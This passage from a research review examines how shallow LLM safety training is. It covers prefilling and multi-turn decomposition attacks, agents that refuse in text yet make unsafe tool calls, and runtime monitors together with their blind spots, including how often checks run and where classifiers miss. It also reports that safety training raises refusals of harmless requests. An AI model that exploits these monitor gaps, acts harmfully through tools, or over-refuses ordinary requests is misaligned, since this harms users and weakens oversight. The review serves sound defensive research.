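Models seem to recover poorly once their reasoning has become harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* found that, on 1,000 harmful prompts, the answer tended to become harmful when the reasoning did. More persuasive prompts could cause both, so this doesn't prove that the reasoning was responsible. Still, the pattern resembles an ordinary model continuing a harmful opening.

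### What safety training does to the reasoning

Ri and colleagues tested six ways of training reasoning models for safety and three ways of inserting safety text while the models reason. The table gives some of the training results. The test requests were unusually hard, so the rates are higher than a typical user would see.

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
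|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, on its own safe traces (ThinkSafe) | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, rewarded for analysis that fits the risk (RAPO) | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| Phi-4, on traces with a key safety sentence (SafeKey) | 47.3% → 52.7% | 38.5% → 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, on 1,000 curated traces (STAR-1) | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Most of the training reduced one kind of error but increased the other. GPT-OSS-20B already had good safety training, and training it to imitate curated traces undid much of that.

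The training also did little to increase the reasoning's influence on the answer. Models trained on their own traces had fewer swings that changed the answer. Training on traces from elsewhere made the outcome harder to predict at the first token but left the number of these swings about the same. The three methods that insert safety text mostly reduced the number, by up to 93% on Phi-4. The models tested were all open and of moderate size, and larger commercial models may use their reasoning better. None of these studies plots recovery against the length of a harmful stretch of reasoning, so the safety depth of a trace, in the sense used for ordinary responses, remains unmeasured.

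### Harm spread over a conversation

A user can also divide a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so that no single reply contains much harm. Ma and colleagues designed ShallowDefend for such attacks. The model produces an assessment and a decision before every reply. They trained it on scripted conversations of up to seven turns, half attacks and half harmless, and rewarded only the final turn. One version of the reward checks by rule whether the decision was "refuse" for an attack and "comply" for a harmless conversation. The other uses a model judge and also allows a safe redirection.

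| Model and training | Safe replies, average of five multi-turn tests | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, XSB | Conversation quality, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 6.20 |
| with rule-based reward | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 5.86 |
| with judge reward | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 5.21 |
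| Qwen3-8B, before | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 6.08 |
| with rule-based reward | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 7.36 |
| with judge reward | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 6.96 |

Without training, the instructions raised average safety to only 60–72%. The best competing method reached 86% on each model. The trained models refused around half of the harmless prompts in XSB, a second over-refusal test, so the loss of helpfulness seems larger than the "modest" one Ma and colleagues describe.

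The trained model's divergence from its untrained version peaks where a decision would normally appear, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ma and colleagues measured the divergence along a reply by the original model, which contains no assessment or decision. Their direct interventions are more convincing. Removing the decision line did more damage than any other change they tried and left the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was before training. Removing the assessment did much less damage and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests.

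Ma and colleagues also tested how far protection extends after the model decides to refuse. They forced that decision, then prefilled the start of a harmful reply. Before training, a few prefilled tokens removed most of the models' protection. After training, Llama resisted short prefills well but became less resistant as they got longer, while Qwen3 improved little. The attacks used in training and testing were scripted, so they didn't adapt when the model refused.

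The theory of why alignment is shallow does not yet cover conversations. Young analyses a single turn, but notes that a model may partly comply in one turn and refuse in the next, and that the harm horizon may span several exchanges. Extending the theory to conversations would require a way to assign credit (to work out how much each turn contributed to the harm), which Young does not provide.

Suppose that a dangerous procedure has three parts, the user asks for one part per turn, and the model answers each question with a probability of 90%. The conversation is harmful only if the model answers all three, so scoring each reply separately would detect no harm. Young's definition still works if the score covers the whole conversation and the user's questions are fixed. The harm information at the three turns is then 0.059, 0.066 and 0.073. Training could therefore push the model to refuse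 at any of them, although thousands of harmless users may ask the first question.

ShallowDefend avoids the problem by giving all the reward to the last turn, where its scripts place the harmful request, but in a real conversation the decisive turn isn't marked in advance. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every turn instead, the model became less safe.

### Whether refusals carry over to actions

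An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching versions of the same requests, with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The lowest figure came from a model that seldom used tools. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) reduced the problem from 25% to 3% on Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% on Qwen3-14B.

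The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) partly separates the two effects. Refusals fell when tools were merely available and fell further when the model had to act through them.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same problem in six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, the model refused in its text but still made the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even with a safety reminder. They describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the final message, after all the calls had ended. Some of these models may have looked up the private data first and then refused to share it, which would count as a successful recovery in a chat.

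In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), some agents refused upon reading the task, while others refused only after several tool calls. Longer contexts increased the share of these late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

The best evidence on later steps comes from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions. The danger, such as a phishing page or a document full of passwords, appears only during the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and most open models did so on more than 90%. Harmful behaviour was substantially less frequent when the instructions were openly malicious. Safety behaviour appeared mainly in the first few steps and seldom returned later. When a second model divided the work into subtasks, Claude's rate rose to 92.7%, because no subtask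 revealed the purpose of the whole task.

### Why an action may be the better unit

A sentence does no harm until someone reads and uses it, but a tool call can do irreversible harm as soon as the software executes it. A model can prevent all the harm from a transfer order by abandoning it as late as the last token, but apologising just after sending it is too late. Safety therefore depends on whether the model can still stop before its next consequential action, however many tokens it has written.

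Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so counting actions is not enough to measure depth either. *SafeBranch* (2026), which studies agents that control physical or simulated bodies, defines a step as safety-critical if the agent could continue the task either safely or unsafely and its choice determines whether the whole run is safe. Few steps meet this definition, and a useful measure of depth for agents would be the share of them at which the model chooses safely, broken down by how much of the task it has already done. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) partly provides this. It includes more than 2,500 agent runs averaging 14.7 turns and tests whether decisions to act or refuse stay consistent as the situation changes.

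Training has also begun to address unsafe actions that agents take before their final message. *COMPASS* (2026) starts from points in the middle of a search agent's risky task and pairs the unsafe next action with a safer one, much as safety recovery examples pair a harmful opening with a refusal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) has a judge examine the whole run, so an unsafe action lowers the reward even if the final message looks fine.

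*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no such training can work, because whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the model sees doesn't contain that. Sending a file, for example, may be routine for one user and theft for another. The paper concludes that developers should limit an agent's permissions from outside. That is sound advice for questions of authority, but it doesn't cover every case. Gupta and colleagues' models refused many of the harmful requests in chat, so they could recognise those from the text alone.

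### The case for one early decision

Ma and colleagues argue, contrary to the usual view of shallow alignment, that if a few early tokens determine the rest of the response, developers should put a well-considered decision there instead of spreading protection over a long output. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* likewise treats safety training as a local correction, on the grounds that a few early tokens usually determine whether the model refuses or complies.

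Early tokens are decisive in current models partly because those models have never learned to change course mid-response. The influence of early tokens therefore can't show that teaching models to change course would be a mistake.

The results support an early decision when the model has all the relevant information before it replies and nobody else can write part of the response. One token at the start of a trace prevented most harmful answers to direct requests, and ShallowDefend did better than six other methods on conversations. But none of those six used safety recovery examples, so the results don't compare ShallowDefend with deeper training. An early decision also doesn't clearly avoid refusals of harmless requests. ShallowDefend raised refusals on XSTest by 10 to 12 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Sharma and Trivedi's recovery training raised them by about 13 points on the same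 model, though with different data and a different judge.

An early decision protects poorly against prefilling, and Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can write in the model's reply. An early decision also can't reflect information that appears later. ShallowDefend partly avoids this limitation by making a new early decision at every turn.

An agent would need to do the same before each consequential action, but it may not reason well at that point. A written assessment helps only if it can change what the agent does next. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model began to reason, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the model's internal state to reverse the choice, the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it.

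## Methods that avoid fixing a depth in training

A developer can also leave the model's training unchanged and control the response as the model writes it. The software that runs the model can check the text at intervals and stop the response if necessary, or it can prevent callers from writing any part of the response. Another approach trains the model to discard harmful text and start again. None of these methods requires choosing a training depth, though most require choosing some other number.

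### Reopening the model's turn

Chat software marks the start of the model's reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to begin refusals directly after this header. Zhang and colleagues use this in their method, Any-Depth Alignment. When the software inserts the header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model returns to the position where it learned to refuse. Its input now also includes part of the harmful answer, which makes the request easier to recognise as harmful.

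The first version of the method needs no training. At a fixed interval, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the response, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software returns the refusal and ends the response. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and the model continues the original response.

The second version replaces this short continuation with a classifier. As the model processes the inserted header, the software reads the internal state x, a list of numbers, at one header token in one of the middle layers. The classifier then computes

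P(harmful) = σ( w · x + b )

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. If the result is above a cutoff, the software stops the response.

Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful responses. They cut each response off at 500 tokens and read the internal state every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on new examples. A classifier that read the state at the latest ordinary token did clearly worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the header states for harmful and harmless responses overlapped right after the request and moved apart as the response grew. The signal therefore gets clearer later in the response, where ordinary safety training has the least effect.

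### What the checks catch

On Gemma-2-9B, after a harmful opening of 500 tokens, the classifier stopped 99.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the benchmark. The continuation method stopped 79% to 94%, and recovery training stopped 47% to 61%. The classifier stayed near 100% on every open model tested, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of its training examples.

This result may overstate how well the method works. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training examples and the harmful openings used in the test came from the same GPT model, which had been fine-tuned to comply. The classifier could have learned to recognise that model's style as well as harm.

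Prompt-based attacks are a better test because the attacked model writes the harmful text itself. The table gives the average success rate of four such attacks on AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens. The last column is for IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate model that reads the whole conversation at each check.

| Model | No checks | Continuation | Classifier | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
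| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The continuation method depends on the model's readiness to refuse, so it helps least on the models that need it most. The classifier works well even on those models, which suggests that they represent harm internally but don't act on it. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate below 3%, but the rate was 5.0% on Qwen2.5 and between 3.5% and 8.0% on a second benchmark. Granite Guardian did better than the classifier on four of the five models.

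Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if any check raised an alarm, however late, so the rates don't show how much harmful text the reader would have received before the alarm. The researchers also report no attack designed to fool the classifier itself.

The classifier holds up better than recovery training when someone fine-tunes the model, but not as well as the abstract implies. After 1,000 updates on ordinary instructions, it still caught more than 99% of 100-token harmful openings on Gemma-2-9B. But the success rate of AutoDAN, the attack that writes readable jailbreak prompts, rose from 2% to 34% after 100 updates and 50% after 500. On Llama-2, no attack had a success rate above 18%. A developer could train a new classifier on the fine-tuned model with little compute, but Zhang and colleagues don't report trying this.

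The classifier rarely raised false alarms. On Gemma-2-9B, it flagged 0.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts and at most 1.8% of the questions in any of seven general benchmarks. The continuation method flagged 6.2% of the XSTest prompts. These figures don't include Gemma's own refusals. It refused 14.0% of the XSTest prompts, and no later check can restore those answers.

Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, roughly as long as writing one more token, because the software reuses the calculations it has stored for the text so far. A separate guard model has to read the whole text from the start, which takes nearly 500 milliseconds once the response reaches 10,000 tokens. The continuation method can take about half a second per check at any length, because it writes up to 20 tokens. It increases the number of tokens the model writes by up to 20% with a check every 100 tokens, and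 by up to 80% with a check every 25 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues had to test Claude Sonnet 4 differently, because outsiders can't read its internal states or insert special tokens. After the harmful opening, they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant". Refusals rose to at least 90% at every length of opening. They assume that the extra message made Anthropic's software insert a new header. But the software combines consecutive assistant messages into one turn, according to Anthropic's current API documentation, *Create a Message*. If that was already so in 2025, Claude received no new header, only a stray word at the end of the harmful text. That word alone may have caused the refusals, since it also produced a strong signal in Llama-3.1 without the rest of the header, but the Claude result would then be weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

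### How often to check

A developer who uses these checks has to decide how often to run them. Zhang and colleagues give an interval of 100 tokens as an example and used 25 in the prompt attacks, but they don't compare intervals.

Frequent checks catch harmful text sooner but have more chances to go wrong. If each check wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is

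1 − (1 − f)^n

If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100 checks would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless responses (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The table applies the same rate to a 2,500-token response, on the assumption that a harmful passage is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks and that the next check catches it.

| Tokens between checks | Number of checks | Harmless responses interrupted | Harmful tokens before the next check, on average | Total time for classifier checks |
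|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 9.5% | about 12 | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5% | 50 | 0.6 seconds |
| 500 | 5 | 0.5% | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring checks read almost the same text. If errors were fully correlated, a response that triggered one false alarm would trigger one at every check, and the software would interrupt only 0.1% of harmless responses, whatever the interval. For 100 checks, the true figure is between 0.1% and 9.5%, which is too wide a range to plan with. The low rate on XSTest, a test of short questions, doesn't narrow it much. A developer needs to measure false alarms per response on long harmless texts about dangerous subjects, instead of relying on the accuracy of a single check.

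If errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row before stopping would cut the chance of a wrongful interruption over 100 checks from 9.5% to about 0.01%. But a chapter on the history of poisons may well set off several checks in succession, so the real gain would be smaller. Waiting for a second alarm would also let through another interval of harmful text whenever the first alarm was correct.

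The software can also hold text back until the next check has passed, so that the reader sees harmful text only when a check misses it. If the model takes 25 milliseconds per token and the interval is 100 tokens, the first words appear 2.5 seconds late. Chatbot users would notice this delay, but it wouldn't matter for a program that waits for the complete response anyway.

Without such a delay, the right interval depends on how quickly a response becomes harmful. If 50 tokens are enough to complete a dangerous answer, checks 100 tokens apart will come too late about half the time. The harm horizon therefore matters here as it does for trained depth, and nobody has measured it for most kinds of request. But the interval is much easier to correct, because a developer can change it without retraining the model. The developer can also vary it by topic, checking every 25 tokens in a conversation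 about chemistry and every 500 in one about poetry.

For agents, Zhang and colleagues suggest running the check immediately before each action, which avoids counting tokens altogether. They have not tested it.

### Classifiers that read the output

A separate classifier can do the same job by reading only the text, without access to the model's internal states, so it works with any model. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains one on 29,000 requests and responses with a harm label for every token. The classifier runs alongside the model and stops the response once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. On average, after reading the first 18% of a response, it performed at least 95% as well as classifiers that read the whole text.

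In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts and fine-tuned five classifiers to recognise the harmful ones. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked harmful responses above safe ones. Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text score. For four of the five, most of the improvement over reading the prompt alone came within the first 10% of the response.

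Percentages can hide how much text is involved. The harmful answers that Zhang and colleagues used as openings averaged more than 3,500 tokens, so 18% of one is over 600 tokens and 30% is over 1,000. That much text might already contain most of what an attacker wanted. A percentage is also of little use as a setting, because the software can't calculate it until the response ends. It has to check at fixed distances instead, so the arithmetic of repeated checks applies.

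The reason to read the response is that the prompt poorly predicts whether the response will be harmful. Of the prompts in the collection, 53% were labeled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the seven models. Most of that 8.5% drew harmful responses from only some of the models, and just 18 prompts did so from all seven. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between malicious prompts and harmful responses, because about five in six of the "malicious" prompts came from collections of attempts to override a model's instructions, not of requests for harmful information. Even so, a filter that rejects every suspicious prompt would turn away many people whom the model would have answered safely.

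Accuracy is the weak point. The best of the five classifiers, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 87.6% of the harmful responses when it read the full text, and 74.9% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Since 3.56% of the test responses were harmful, it must have wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the safe ones. If only one response in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would produce about 12 false alarms for every correct one. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer suspicious prompts than this test did. But the 1.1% rate is for a single reading, and a monitor that stops at the first alarm reads each response many times, which gives it more chances to flag a safe one.

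### Discarding text and starting again

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains the model to produce a reset token when it has written something unsafe, and then to answer again from the beginning instead of ending the response. The discarded text stays in the model's input, which can help it write a safer second answer, but the software removes everything up to the reset token before returning the result. The method allows one reset per response. The paper reports that the second attempt was almost always safe.

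Starting over discards pages of acceptable text when only one sentence is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains the model to go back to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe part. An operator can turn backtracking off for a particular safety policy, or change how readily it happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) simplifies the procedure. The model produces a token for the kind of violation, then one for the number of tokens to delete, and continues from there.

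The quality of the training examples mattered a good deal. In the 2025 method, one model wrote questions and answers on various topics and another marked the violations. In the 2026 paper, Gemini 2.0 judged a model trained this way on ordinary conversations. The model scored 28.2%, significantly worse than a standard chat model. The newer method starts from a complete safe answer, so the right place to return to and the right continuation are known in advance. A model trained with it scored 49.4%, with answer quality preserved.

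Backtracking makes a false alarm less serious. If the model needlessly resets while answering a harmless request, the user waits longer but still gets an answer, whereas a refusal halfway through leaves them with a fragment. Backtracking therefore suits the long, sensitive texts on which ordinary recovery training is most likely to cause mistaken refusals.

Using a reset token doesn't fully solve the problem of depth, however. The model still has to produce the token even 500 tokens into a harmful answer, and it learns to do so from examples in which harmful text of some length comes first. The reset token serves the same purpose as a recovery phrase such as "I cannot", and there is no obvious reason why a model trained on short harmful passages should recover from long ones more reliably with it. The three papers mainly improve what happens after the model produces the token.

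The method also relies on the software to hide the discarded text. If a service displays each word as the model writes it, the reader sees the harmful part before the model resets. The service can hold text back, which causes the same delay as periodic checks. But the model can reset at any time, so only holding back the whole response removes the risk completely.

### Who may write the opening

Most measurements of safety depth rely on prefilling attacks, which a company can block if it hosts its own model, and several companies now do. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, as of November 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, Claude 4.6, and all later models reject any request that ends with a partly written reply. Older Claude models that support prefilling still accept such requests. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation describes the same rule for that model, released in July 2026,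 and Google tells developers to remove prefilled turns when they switch to it or to the Flash-Lite model released alongside it.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Create a model response* says that the service presumes assistant messages in a request are the model's earlier replies. A user on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, says that OpenAI does not let callers have the model continue such a message. This is not official policy, but it fits the documentation.

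Other companies offer prefilling as a feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to make a reply start with Python code, so that the model writes no explanation. In 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation still listed the option, which by then also let callers write the start of the model's reasoning. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* recommends fixed openings for keeping a reply in one language, saving tokens, role-play and preventing jailbreaks. Using them against jailbreaks makes sense when the business that runs a chatbot writes the opening and its users can't change it, since a safe opening steers the model just as a harmful one does. Huawei Cloud, which hosts open-weight models including DeepSeek's, documented the feature in August 2026. A model's exposure to prefilling therefore depends on who hosts it as well as on who trained it.

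The restriction is somewhat inconvenient for developers. Anthropic suggests that they instead control the format of replies through instructions or a setting that enforces a given structure. The restriction also prevents outside researchers from measuring how well these models recover from a harmful opening. They can't use the public service to repeat Zhang and colleagues' prefilling test of Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude 4.6 or later. The companies can still run the test internally, and publishing the results would show whether the newer models are themselves safer or are only protected by the restriction.

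Blocking prefilling does not stop a caller from writing a prompt that persuades the model to start a harmful answer itself, or from inventing earlier replies in which the model seems to have complied. An invented history should be less dangerous than a prefilled opening of the same length, because the model's new reply would start after a fresh header, as in Any-Depth Alignment.

The restriction is impossible with released weights because whoever runs the model controls its first tokens and can disable any outside filter, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*.

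### Choosing a method

| Method | What it protects against | Main drawbacks | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopened turn with classifier | Harmful text from any source, wherever a check falls | Needs internal states; weaker after some fine-tuning | Interval and cutoff |
| Reopened turn with continuation | The same, if the model already refuses well | Up to 20 extra tokens per check | Interval and length of continuation |
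| Separate classifier | Harmful text from any model | A second model to run; false alarms | Interval, or number of harmful tokens, and cutoff |
| Backtracking | Harmful text that the model recognises as it writes | Retraining; wasted tokens; delayed display | Training examples and how far to go back |
| No caller-written openings | Prefilling only | Loss of legitimate uses | Which models and callers to restrict |

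For a hosted model, blocking prefilling is the obvious first step because it takes almost no computation, produces no false alarms and prevents all attacks that rely on prefilling. Checks during the response can then deal with harmful answers that the model starts on its own. A company that trained the model can read its internal states, so it can run the fast classifier often and perhaps call a slower guard model only when the classifier raises an alarm. This would combine the classifier's speed with the guard's accuracy, but a harmful answer that the classifier missed would never reach the guard.

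Deeper training is still useful on such a service because it can stop harmful answers that the checks miss. If the checks missed 2% of harmful answers and the model abandoned half of those by itself, 1% would get through. The two safeguards may fail on the same requests, which would reduce the benefit. A developer could find out by testing them together.

Developers have far fewer ways to protect a model once they release its weights. A user can skip the checks, set the probability of a reset token to zero and write any opening for the response, so any remaining protection must come from how the model continues. Trained depth therefore matters most for open-weight models, even though a short round of fine-tuning can remove it.
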